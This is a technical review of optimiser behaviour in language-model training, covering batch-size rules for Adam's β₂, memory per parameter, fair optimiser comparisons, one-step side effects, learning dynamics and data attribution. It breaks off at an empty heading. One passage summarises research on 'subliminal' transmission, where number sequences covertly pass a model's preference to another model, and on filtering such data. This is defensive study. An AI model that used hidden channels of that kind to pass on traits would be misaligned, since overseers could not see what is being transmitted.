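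Earlier studies had found that Adam did badly with small batches. Marek and colleagues attribute this to leaving β₂ unchanged. With β₂ = 0.95, a squared gradient loses half its weight in v after 13.5 steps. For batches of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, this half-life is about 14 million tokens. At a batch size of 1, it is only about 28,000 tokens, so v depends on a handful of noisy gradients. Their rule keeps the half-life constant in tokens:

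new β₂ = (old β₂)^(new batch size / old batch size)

Reducing the batch size from 512 to 1 changes β₂ from 0.95 to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. Its half-life becomes about 6,900 steps, which is still 14 million tokens. Marek and colleagues left β₁ at 0.9, which worked well at every batch size. They then repeated an experiment by Xiao in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. Keeping the half-life of β₂ fixed in tokens removed the disadvantage.

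The rule converts a good β₂ at one batch size to its equivalent at another, but it does not provide the initial value. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, Google's four-billion-parameter model, they started from β₂ = 0.95 at a batch size of 16. The rule converts this to 0.997 at a batch size of 1, instead of 0.9999.

*Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam* (2026) proposes a different rule for Adam with β₁ = β₂: the averages should be renewed the same number of times during the useful part of every training run. For a fixed amount of data, this rule changes β₂ much as the half-life rule does, but it also changes β₁. When training is longer, it lengthens the averages, whereas the half-life rule does not change them.

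In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tested hundreds of rules for moving a combination of Muon and AdamW to larger batches. The best rule overall on language models adjusted AdamW's β₂ as Marek and colleagues recommend, but the best rule on an image classifier left β₂ unchanged.

There is less agreement about the learning rate. Theorists often recommend scaling Adam's rate with the square root of the batch size, which makes it 32 times higher for a batch of 1,024 than for a batch of 1. Marek and colleagues found that a factor of about 3 worked better. Dang and colleagues found in language model experiments that the square-root rule worked best for moderate increases in batch size, but leaving the rate unchanged worked best for the largest ones. For SGD, the traditional rule is to scale the rate in proportion to the batch size. Running a new sweep is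 safer than relying on any of these rules.

### Does SGD still work on larger models?

Marek and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. Plain SGD with a batch size of 1 matched AdamW with a batch size of 512, while Adam and Adafactor with a batch size of 1 beat it. But they ran the AdamW baseline with the settings published for GPT-3, without tuning, whereas they chose the learning rates for SGD and Adafactor from four options each.

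When the learning rate of every optimiser was tuned on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, Adam and Adafactor with a batch size of 1 matched AdamW with a batch size of 512, and SGD did slightly worse. This fairer comparison supports using small batches more strongly than it supports the claim that SGD performs as well as AdamW.

The Gemma experiment fine-tuned the model on competition mathematics for five epochs and tried eight learning rates for each method. Adam could use a batch size of 1 when β₂ was set by the half-life rule. Adafactor with a batch size of 1 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and memory. The experiment compared Adam and Adafactor against LoRA and did not test SGD, so it is not evidence for using SGD in supervised fine-tuning.

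### When to accumulate gradients

Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several small batches before making one update, to imitate a batch too large for memory. Marek and colleagues recommend against it on a single device. Sixteen small batches could instead give sixteen updates for almost the same computation, and in their experiments those updates were at least as useful as one large update. Accumulation also needs memory for the running sum. Without accumulation, a program can update each layer during backpropagation and discard that layer's gradient immediately. A 13-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision takes 26 gigabytes and fits on a 40-gigabyte processor, but a sum of gradients in the same precision takes another 26 gigabytes, so the two don't fit together.

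The smallest possible batch is usually not the fastest. In their experiments, batch sizes of 1 and 2 cut the use of the processor's computing capacity by roughly 30% to 70%. They recommend the smallest batch that keeps the processor busy, which may be a few thousand tokens on one device.

Gradient accumulation is useful when updates are slow. If many processors each hold a copy of the model, they have to combine their gradients before every update. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that accumulating gradients first was essential for using up to 512 processors efficiently. However, the larger batches made poorer use of the data, and the final training run used only 40 processors. Accumulation also helps when the optimiser's averages are too large for the processor's own memory, because fetching them slows every update. *MLP-Offload* (2025) accumulates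 gradients over as many as 16 small batches so that the averages are fetched less often.

Gradient accumulation should give the same gradient as a single large batch, but the way the program averages the loss can prevent this. Suppose one small batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900. If the program averages the loss within each batch and then averages the two results, each token in the first batch counts nine times as much as one in the second. The program should instead add up the loss over both batches and divide by 1,000, the total number of answer tokens.

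*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell from 63% to 38% when the program accumulated gradients over four batches of 2,048, even though every run used 8,192 examples per update. The average gradient norm rose from 0.38 to 65. Ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain so large a change, so something else in the training setup probably depended on the size of the smaller batches. Before adding accumulation to a working recipe, it is worth checking that the gradient stays the same.

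### Memory for a seven-billion-parameter model

Kumar and colleagues put the memory needed per parameter at 8 bytes for SGD, 12 for SGD with momentum and 16 for AdamW. These figures correspond to storing the weight, its gradient and each running average as 32-bit (four-byte) numbers. The table extends the calculation to other methods.

| Method | Numbers kept | Bytes per parameter | Seven billion parameters |
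|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 32-bit weights and gradients | 8 | 56 GB |
| SGD with momentum | The same, plus one average | 12 | 84 GB |
| Muon, with AdamW for some weights | One average for matrices, two for the rest | 12 to 16 | Somewhat over 84 GB |
| AdamW | 32-bit weights and gradients, plus two averages | 16 | 112 GB |
| Adafactor | 32-bit weights and gradients, plus row and column averages | Just over 8 | About 56 GB |
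| Adafactor, updating layer by layer | 16-bit weights, plus row and column averages | About 2 | About 14 GB |
| LoRA | Frozen 16-bit weights, plus small trained matrices | About 2 | About 15 GB |

The LoRA row assumes 40 million trained numbers at 16 bytes each, which adds 0.64 gigabytes to the 14 for the frozen weights.

Many programs compute with 16-bit weights and gradients but keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. AdamW then again needs 16 bytes per parameter (2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4), and SGD again needs 8. For Qwen3-1.7B, SGD should therefore use 13.6 gigabytes less memory than AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues measured a difference of 15.7 gigabytes, because with SGD the program also needed less space for communication between processors.

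The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. These take more memory as the batch grows. They are probably why Kumar and colleagues measured a memory saving of only 33% with SGD on a large vision Transformer, rather than the 50% expected from the per-parameter figures.

Storing weights only in 16 bits is risky with small batches, because ordinary rounding would erase an update of 0.00001 to a weight near 0.02. Stochastic rounding instead has about a one in twelve chance of moving the weight to the next bfloat16 number, about 0.00012 away, so the change is correct on average. Marek and colleagues used this method when they fine-tuned Gemma with Adafactor, and found no statistically significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit weights.

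Adafactor can therefore train every weight in about as much memory as LoRA needs. LoRA is still a reasonable choice, since it came close to full fine-tuning in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. But its results depend heavily on tuning: in one set of tests in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), plain LoRA's average score rose from 54 to 91 when the learning rate went from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

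### Checking whether a comparison was fair

Many apparent advances came from tuning some methods better than others. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods and found that plain LoRA often matched or beat its supposed improvements once each method had a suitable learning rate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about optimisers. Many papers had claimed that their optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but the optimisers were only about 1.1 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

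A reader can check a comparison on these points:

- Each optimiser should have its own learning-rate sweep and a similar number of trials. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) ran SGD and AdamW at the same rate of 10⁻³ with strong weight decay, and SGD learned almost nothing. The paper itself calls this a limited test. It shows that SGD failed at that setting, but not that SGD cannot learn the task.
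- The best learning rate should lie inside the range tested. If it is at the edge, the optimiser might have done better beyond it.
- The baseline may need more than a good learning rate. Ranganath also lists warmup, β₁ and β₂, weight decay, numerical precision and the choice of which parameters to exempt from decay.
- The runs should use the same clipping and the same schedule. The paper should also say where clipping happens. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026), clipping every small batch before accumulation worked better than clipping the accumulated gradient once. Even an identical threshold can affect optimisers differently. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD with momentum diverged at large batch sizes without clipping but did equally well without it at small ones.
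- All runs should process the same number of tokens and finish their schedules. Wen and Hall found that two optimisers can swap places late in training as the learning rate falls, so losses from halfway through can mislead.
- The batch size should be close to the one the reader plans to use, or the paper should test several. Dang and colleagues retuned five optimisers at every batch size. SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, was best with batches of up to a million tokens, but Shampoo beat it at two million.
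- Each result should come from several random seeds, and the difference between optimisers should be larger than the variation between seeds. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), AdamW's loss rose from 3.37 to 3.96 when the batch grew from 0.5 to 2 million tokens. One seed is probably enough to show a change that large. It would not be enough to separate SOAP from Shampoo at a million tokens, where one comparison by Dang and colleagues found a difference of about 0.0003.

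## Short-run results: what one step does to the model's other behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of example can change its behaviour on others. For instance, training on medical questions might make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. Theoretical explanations of such side effects often start from one small step of gradient descent, and a short calculation shows whether the explanation could fail with AdamW.

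### The first-order change

Let f be a smooth number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model refuses a particular request. When the weights change by a small Δ, f changes by approximately ∇f·Δ, where ∇f is the list of f's slopes with respect to each parameter. The step of gradient descent is −ηg, so it changes f by about

−η ∇f·g

Training lowers f if the two lists of slopes have a positive dot product and raises it if the dot product is negative. An optimiser with a preconditioner D changes f by about

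−η ∇f·Dg

For Adam without momentum, D multiplies each parameter's gradient by its own positive factor, 1/(√v + ε). These factors can reverse the step's effect on f. Suppose the network has three parameters, with g = (10, 1, 1) and ∇f = (1, −2, −2).

| Parameter | g | Slope of f | Slope of f × g | Slope of f × sign(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
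| Third | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | | 6 | −3 |

Gradient descent lowers f by 6η, whereas sign descent raises it by 3η. Gradient descent mostly moves the first parameter, whose gradient is ten times larger, while sign descent moves all three by the same amount. Adam's first step in a fine-tuning run is sign descent, so an argument that depends on the sign of ∇f·g may already be wrong at that step.

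This reversal cannot happen if every parameter's contribution to ∇f·g has the same sign, because the factors in D are all positive. If the signs are mixed, the result depends on how much the factors vary. In the example, the positive and negative contributions add up to 10 and 4 in size, a ratio of 2.5, so the total is guaranteed to keep its sign if the largest factor in D is less than 2.5 times the smallest. Sign descent exceeds that limit here because its factors are 0.1, 1 and 1, a tenfold range.

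In a large network the positive and negative contributions may nearly cancel, and Adam's factors can differ by much more than tenfold, so this guarantee will rarely apply. But a wide range of factors does not by itself cause a reversal, because factors unrelated to the contributions tend to scale both sides by similar proportions. The sign flips only when the parameters with small gradients, which Adam scales up relative to the others, mostly push f the other way. How often that happens in real fine-tuning is an empirical question.

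### What still holds for the training loss

If f is the training loss, then ∇f = g and the first-order change is −η g·Dg. For a diagonal D with positive entries, this is −η times a weighted sum of squared gradient components, so it cannot be positive. In the example, gradient descent lowers the loss by 102η and sign descent lowers it by 12η. Muon without momentum also cannot raise the loss to first order, because the dot product of a gradient matrix with its orthogonalised version is the sum of the gradient's singular values, which is never negative. An argument that relies only on the training loss falling therefore still holds when the optimiser changes, provided the steps are small and use the current full gradient.

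Momentum removes the guarantee, because m can keep a parameter moving in its old direction after its gradient has changed sign, as when Adam overshot the minimum of the quadratic. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) proposes updating m differently, based on a result that how closely m aligns with the full gradient determines how much the loss falls at each step. In a run with a 67-million-parameter model, AdamW with this change kept m more closely aligned with a held-out gradient at every recorded step than ordinary AdamW.

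Batch noise can also break the guarantee, even for plain SGD, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch may raise it on the full dataset. SGD's average step still points in a direction that lowers the full-dataset loss, but Adam's may not, as Reddi and colleagues showed with their example.

AdamW's weight decay adds another change, −ηλ∇f·θ, which does not depend on the training example. To measure an example's immediate effect under the real optimiser, one can save the weights and the optimiser's state, take one step with the example in the batch, restore everything, and take the step again without it. The difference in f between the two results is the effect, with momentum and weight decay accounted for. Comparing this difference with the first-order prediction shows whether the step was small enough for the formula to be accurate. The weights should be in 32-bit precision, because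 rounding to bfloat16 could erase the changes.

### Learning dynamics

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the one-step formula to a language model's answers. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the full derivation, starting with a classifier. The network produces a score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. After one SGD step on example u, the log-probabilities on another example, o, change by approximately

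−η A K G

Each factor has a separate role:

- G is the model's error on example u, which is its predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right label and 0 for the rest).
- K contains the dot products between the slopes of the scores on o and the slopes of the scores on u. It measures how far a change learned on u carries over to o.
- A converts changes in the scores on o into changes in log-probability. It subtracts their probability-weighted average from each one, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

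For example, suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on both examples, and the first answer is correct for u. Then G is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If K multiplies by k, the scores on o change by ηk × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). The probability-weighted average of these changes is 0.12ηk, so the log-probabilities change by ηk × (0.38, −0.42, −0.32).

Ren illustrates K with handwritten digits. One step on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4, but hardly affects its prediction for a 0, which looks less like a 4.

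In the language model experiments, Ren fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. For 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the log-probability of 14 kinds of response, including the training answer, rephrased versions of it, and ungrammatical text. The training answer became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions became more likely at first, then less likely, while ungrammatical responses became less likely throughout. Ren attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. Raising the probability of the training answer also raises that of similar answers through K, but every answer loses probability when another gains it. As the model learns the training answer, G shrinks, and the first effect becomes too weak to offset the second.

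Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same mechanism may strengthen some hallucinations, because a model can reuse phrases or facts from the answer to one question when it answers another. They also use this mechanism to explain why too much direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, can make even the preferred answers less likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

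The derivation uses SGD's step, and Ren mentions in a footnote that the mechanisms in RMSProp and Adam may be worth adding. A and G carry over unchanged because they describe the model's probabilities and do not depend on the optimiser. If momentum is off and v comes from earlier steps, one can put Adam's factors inside K, between the two sets of slopes, and keep the rest of the formula. The claim that similar examples affect each other most then has to be tested again, because two examples may have similar gradients before rescaling but not after it.

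The explanation for the later decline of rephrased answers is less certain. Under SGD, a smaller G directly means smaller steps. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, so a slow, general decline in G shortens its steps much less. The measured rise and fall of the rephrased answers in those runs stands regardless of which optimiser was used, but the explanation of its timing must take the optimiser into account.

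Later papers have mostly reused the gradient-descent formula. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to models that refuse harmless requests, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends it to models that handle images and text. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use it to explain how one network can pass an ability to another through seemingly unrelated outputs.

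*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that one step of training on u changes the log-probability of v by the same amount as one step on v changes that of u. This symmetry follows from the dot product of the two gradients, which is the same in either order, but it doesn't hold for sign descent. Suppose the gradients of the losses on two examples are (10, 1, 1) and (1, −2, −2). Under gradient descent, training on either example lowers the loss on the other by 6η. Under sign descent, training on the first raises the second's loss by 3η, while training on the second lowers the first's by 8η.

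### Data attribution

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a model's behaviour. In 2020 Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn, which adds up the first-order changes over training. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, write it for SGD with one example per step. The influence of training example z on a test example z′ is the sum over epochs of

η ∇ℓ(z′)·∇ℓ(z)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. A large positive value means that training on z lowered the loss on z′.

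Xia and colleagues wanted to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill. Because people fine-tune language models with Adam, they replaced ∇ℓ(z) with the update that Adam would make if z were the next example. This update depends on the running averages m and v, which depend on the data chosen for training, so they first trained a LoRA version of the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the data and used m and v from that run.

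They also replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, which ignores the magnitude of the vectors. An example's gradient is an average over its answer's tokens and tends to be larger when the answer is short, so selecting examples by dot product favoured short answers and produced worse training data.

LESS selected the highest-scoring 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, questions in several languages, and difficult reasoning. Training on the selected data often gave better results than training on all of it. This shows that the whole method is useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from allowing for Adam, since LESS also uses cosine similarity and a warm-up run. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) separates the parts of such selection methods and compares LESS's Adam-based score with other measures.

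LESS's score covers only the next step. With β₁ = 0.9, m applies only 10% of an example's gradient at that step and spreads the other 90% over later steps. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these delayed effects with a formula that splits a trained model's prediction into its prediction before training, a contribution from every training example at every step, and a contribution from weight decay. At each step, an example's contribution uses all its gradients so far, with their current weights in m, divided by the current √v̂ + ε.

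The formula is exact even for large steps because it averages the slope of the prediction along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, rather than using only the slope at the start. A computer has to approximate this average from a finite number of points. With 10 points per step, the formula reproduced 74.8% of the decisions of a small Transformer trained on modular addition. With 100 points, it reproduced all of them, as well as every decision of two image classifiers.

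*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) derives similar but approximate formulas for SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. In these formulas, momentum gives older gradients exponentially less weight, and the adaptive methods rescale each parameter's contribution over time.

An exact division of credit does not show what would have happened without a particular example. Each example affects v, which scales the contributions of all the others, and removing one would change every later gradient. The full decomposition is also large, because it has a number for every combination of step, parameter, training example and output. Eichin and colleagues make it smaller by summing over whichever of these the user does not need.

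Retraining on selected data tests an attribution score more directly. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on number sequences written by another model that had a favourite animal. The sequences never mentioned the animal, but could pass on the preference. The researchers scored the sequences, split them into ten equal groups by score, and trained a new model on each. If a score works, the top group should pass on the preference much more strongly than the bottom one.

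They compared EK-FAC, which rescales gradients using an estimate of the loss's curvature, with the cosine between ordinary gradients. When they scored individual tokens, the difference between EK-FAC's top and bottom groups was between 0.25 and 1.3 times the full effect of fine-tuning. The two cosine-based methods had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings. But EK-FAC was unreliable for scoring whole sequences. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, the top 30% of sequences had the full effect, but for three combinations of model and animal, EK-FAC had no detectable effect.

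These results suggest that rescaling gradients can greatly affect attribution. They do not test LESS's correction, because EK-FAC's rescaling comes from curvature, not from Adam's running averages. Anyone using such scores to remove harmful data should first check that retraining without the suspect examples changes the behaviour.

### The kernel view of fine-tuning

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions under which the one-step formula covers a longer run. Each step must be small enough that the network's output changes in proportion to the change in the weights, and the slopes of the output must stay close to their pretrained values. A fixed table of similarities between examples, called a kernel, then describes the whole run.

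Take a network with one output, F(x). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on training example u is χ∇F(u), where χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. An SGD step changes the weights by −ηχ∇F(u), so the output on another example x changes by about

−ηχ ∇F(x)·∇F(u)

The dot product is the ordinary kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel. For sign descent, the step is −η sign(χ) sign(∇F(u)), and the output on x changes by about

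−η sign(χ) ∇F(x)·sign(∇F(u))

This dot product is the sign-based kernel, which Malladi and colleagues propose for the early part of training with Adam. It is asymmetric because it uses only the signs of the training example's slopes but keeps the sizes of the other example's. With slopes of (1, −2, −2) for x and (10, 1, 1) for u, the ordinary kernel is 6 and the sign-based one is −3. The factor in front of the kernel also changes from χ to sign(χ). As the model learns u, χ shrinks towards zero and SGD's effect fades, but sign(χ) stays at +1 or −1 as long as any error remains.

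The standard method for predicting with a kernel requires the kernel to be symmetric, so Malladi and colleagues also tested a version that takes the signs of both sets of slopes. This version does not follow from the derivation. For the two examples above, it gives −1.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Each task was written as a sentence with a gap. After a film review, for example, the model had to complete "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible". The table shows accuracy on four tasks with 64 examples per class.

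| Task | SGD | Ordinary kernel | Adam | Sign kernel, symmetric | Sign kernel, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% | 76.9% | 64.1% | 66.8% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% | 92.6% | 82.0% | 21.0% |

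The kernels consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's score on 12 of the 14 tasks. On 8 of the 14, the runs also met the researchers' tests for the two conditions. The researchers attribute most of the failures to badly worded prompts, such as the one for TREC, which was just a gap followed by a colon and the question. The asymmetric kernel's performance on TREC may have collapsed because of the unusual method they had to use to make predictions with it.

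The thresholds were chosen by hand and were lenient. A run could pass the first condition even if the linear approximation recovered only half of fine-tuning's improvement. On the news task, the kernels worked well but training with Adam did not meet the conditions, probably because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too high for the approximation to hold.

The scores also provide little evidence about side effects, because the researchers fitted each kernel to the training data and measured accuracy on the same task. They did not test whether the kernel predicted how each training step changed other behaviour. SGD and Adam had similar accuracy here, as did their kernels on most tasks, but two models that classify reviews equally well may still differ in other ways. A test of the kernel view for side effects would predict the change in an unrelated behaviour and compare it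 with the measured change.

Malladi and colleagues prove that if SGD follows its kernel, then LoRA trained with SGD at a high enough rank follows almost the same kernel. Their proof relies on random projections roughly preserving dot products. It does not cover LoRA with Adam, because these projections do not preserve the signs of individual entries. The sign-based kernel applies only to early training. Littwin and Yang found in 2023 that, in general, no kernel can describe Adam's training with large batches.

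### Why rotated coordinates matter

The result of a gradient descent step does not depend on how the parameter axes are oriented. Rotating the coordinates by a matrix R changes the weights θ to Rθ and the gradient g to Rg. One step then gives Rθ − ηRg = R(θ − ηg), which is the original result in the new coordinates. Dot products such as ∇f·g also stay the same.

Unlike gradient descent, sign descent takes a step that depends on the choice of coordinate axes. For a gradient of (10, 1), it moves both parameters by η. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is about (6.4, 7.8), and sign descent again moves both coordinates by η. Rotating this step back gives a move of 1.41η in the first parameter and zero in the second. Adam's step also depends on the axes because Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

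Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, measured how much this affects training. They left the network unchanged but rotated its gradients before passing them to AdamW, then rotated the resulting step back. A random rotation of all the parameters together slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision Transformer. It had little effect on ResNet-50, where Adam has no advantage over SGD. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also found that Adam trained GPT-2 significantly worse after a random rotation.

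Some other axes work better than the usual ones, though. Rotating only the weights that lead to the same neuron did no significant harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. When Maes and colleagues aligned the axes with the singular directions of each layer's gradient and updated them every 200 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than without rotation.

These experiments concern the speed of pretraining, but the choice of axes can also change what a model learns, as Singh (2026) shows in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. In an attention head, the scores that relate tokens to one another depend only on the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. Rotating both in the same way leaves this product, and therefore everything the model does, unchanged. Singh trained pairs of Transformers that differed only by such rotations. With gradient descent, the two models in each pair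 stayed equivalent apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%.

LoRA has the same symmetry, because rotating the space between its two thin matrices doesn't change their product BA. Adam's first step again had different effects on equivalent copies. Muon's update rotates with the weights under this kind of rotation within a matrix, so its first step has the same effect on both copies. This would not hold for a rotation that mixed the weights of different matrices.

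Singh's pairs show that two models can give identical answers, have the same loss, and have gradients with the same lengths and dot products, yet change differently after one Adam step on the same example. Those quantities therefore do not determine what Adam will do, and a proof that uses only them cannot be repaired for Adam just by adding a constant. The proof also needs some fact about individual parameters, such as which ones have large gradients and how the behaviour in question depends on them.

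## Long-run results: where training ends up

Many theorems describe the end of training instead of a single step. They cover whether the gradient goes to zero, which of many perfect solutions the weights approach, and how sharply the loss curves there. Researchers proved most of these results for gradient descent first, and the Adam versions often reach different conclusions. Most of the theorems also assume training runs far longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

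### Reaching a point of zero gradient

The standard guarantee for gradient descent follows from the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ and η = 1/ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2ℓ). The total fall cannot exceed δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one, so at least one of the first T steps must have

‖g‖² ≤ 2ℓδ / T

Taking four times as many steps therefore halves the upper bound on the gradient's length. Batch noise slows this down. Peng and colleagues note that, for smooth losses that may have many valleys, the best possible rate with noisy gradients is T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound then takes sixteen times as many steps.

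Adam has no such guarantee for arbitrary β₁ and β₂. In the earlier example by Reddi and colleagues, Adam ends at the worst allowed value of θ. Zhang points out that neither a random batch order nor a learning rate that falls as 1/√t prevents this.

That example keeps θ between −1 and 1, and without such limits the failure can be worse. Zhang constructed a problem whose three-batch version has the gradients 3θ, −θ and −θ. The average loss is θ²/6, so gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to θ = 0. Sign descent, which is Adam with β₁ = β₂ = 0, takes one step towards zero and two steps away from it in each pass, so θ grows without limit.

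Zhang's convergence theorem avoids such cases by fixing the problem before choosing β₂. It makes these assumptions:

- β₁ is below √β₂, and 1 − β₂ is at most a constant times 1/n⁵, where n is the number of batches.
- The learning rate falls as 1/√t.
- Each batch's gradient changes at a bounded rate as the weights move.
- The batch gradients can be large only where the full gradient is large, apart from a constant amount of noise.

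Even then, Adam may only get close to a point of zero gradient unless the constant noise is absent. The condition on β₂ is also extremely strict. For 478 batches, n⁵ is about 2.5 × 10¹³, so the theorem is unlikely to cover β₂ = 0.999. Zhang does not claim that the threshold is tight, and Adam usually works well far outside it.

Peng and colleagues prove that Adam can match the best rate of T^(−1/4) with 1 − β₂ proportional to T^(−3/4). For 478 steps, this gives a β₂ of about 0.99 if the unknown constant is 1, which is much closer to normal practice. However, their proof assumes that the ratios |m|/√v of different parameters are independent draws from one distribution. To check this, they compared the distributions of the ratios in two random groups of parameters from the same layer. Two such groups will usually look alike even if the individual parameters behave differently, so the test is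 weak evidence for the assumption.

Adam can also settle at the wrong point on a simple problem. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies the loss ‖θ − x‖², where each example x takes one of two values. The minimum is the mean of the data, and SGD with a suitably falling learning rate converges to it. Adam converges to it at every batch size only if the two values are equally likely. The theorem assumes β₁² < β₂, a positive ε, and learning rates that go to zero, but not too quickly.

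Sign descent shows where the error comes from. Suppose x is 0 three quarters of the time and 1 otherwise, so the best θ is 0.25. With one example per batch, sign descent pushes θ down in three steps out of four, so θ ends near 0, the median. Larger batches reduce the error because their averages are closer to 0.25. In Adam, a β₂ near 1 also reduces it because v hardly changes between batches. For strongly convex losses, whose curvature has a positive lower bound, Dereich and colleagues bound the remaining error by a multiple of (1 − β₂)/B, provided the batch size B is large enough and Adam's weights stay bounded. Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 makes this bound 50 times smaller.

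### Which perfect solution the weights approach

Suppose a classifier labels an example x positive if the score w·x is above zero. The training data are separable if some w classifies every example correctly, in which case infinitely many do. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−w·x)) for a positive example, never reaches zero, so training keeps lowering it by making w longer, even though only the direction of w affects the labels.

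A classifier's margin is its smallest score on the training data, with the sign reversed for negative examples, divided by the size of its weight vector. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest margin under the Euclidean norm. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that full-batch Adam with ε = 0 maximises the margin under the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute weight.

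A single positive example, (3, 1), shows the difference. Every gradient is a negative multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent adds multiples of (3, 1) to w. Adam moves both weights by about the same amount, so its w grows along (1, 1).

| Direction of w | Score on (3, 1) | Margin, Euclidean norm | Margin, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 4.00 |

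Each direction has the larger margin under its own norm. Both classify the training example correctly, but they put a new example at (1, −2) in opposite classes, because it scores 1 with the first direction and −1 with the second.

In practice ε is positive, and on separable data the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε. Adam then divides by a nearly constant number, and in the limit it also finds the largest Euclidean margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long this takes with full batches and a small ε. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient after about (log 1/ε)² steps, up to a constant factor. For ε = 10⁻⁸, (log 1/ε)² is about 340. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest maximum-norm margin. Reaching a Euclidean margin larger than that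 of any maximum-norm solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε.

The second phase is slow because the weight vector is already long and the gradients are tiny. With the single example (3, 1), the gradient shrinks to about 10⁻⁸ when the score reaches 18.4, and Adam's w is then about (4.6, 4.6). Later steps point along (3, 1), but each one raises the score and makes the next gradient smaller. For w to point along (2, 1), it would have to reach about (18.4, 9.2), which would take roughly 10²⁰ more steps at a constant learning rate of 0.1. The maximum-norm result is therefore the relevant one for full-batch Adam in any run of practical length.

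Small batches can change the result much sooner. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) prove that Adam with one example per step and ε = 0 tends to the largest Euclidean margin when the entries within each example all have the same absolute value.

Two positive examples, (1, 1) and (2, −2), show why. If the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −1 for both, their gradients are (−1, −1) and (−2, 2), and the squared gradients average 2.5 for each parameter. Adam with a β₂ near 1 therefore divides both parameters' gradients by the same number, which leaves the direction unchanged. The full gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so full-batch Adam divides the first entry by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and both parameters move equally far.

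On other data, the direction depends on the examples. When Baek and colleagues trained on ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with a batch size of 1 ended closer to the Euclidean solution than to the maximum-norm one. Signum (sign descent with momentum) still reaches the maximum-norm solution at any batch size if its momentum coefficient is close enough to 1. Sign descent is therefore a poor substitute for Adam in proofs about small batches.

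### AdamW and the size of the weights

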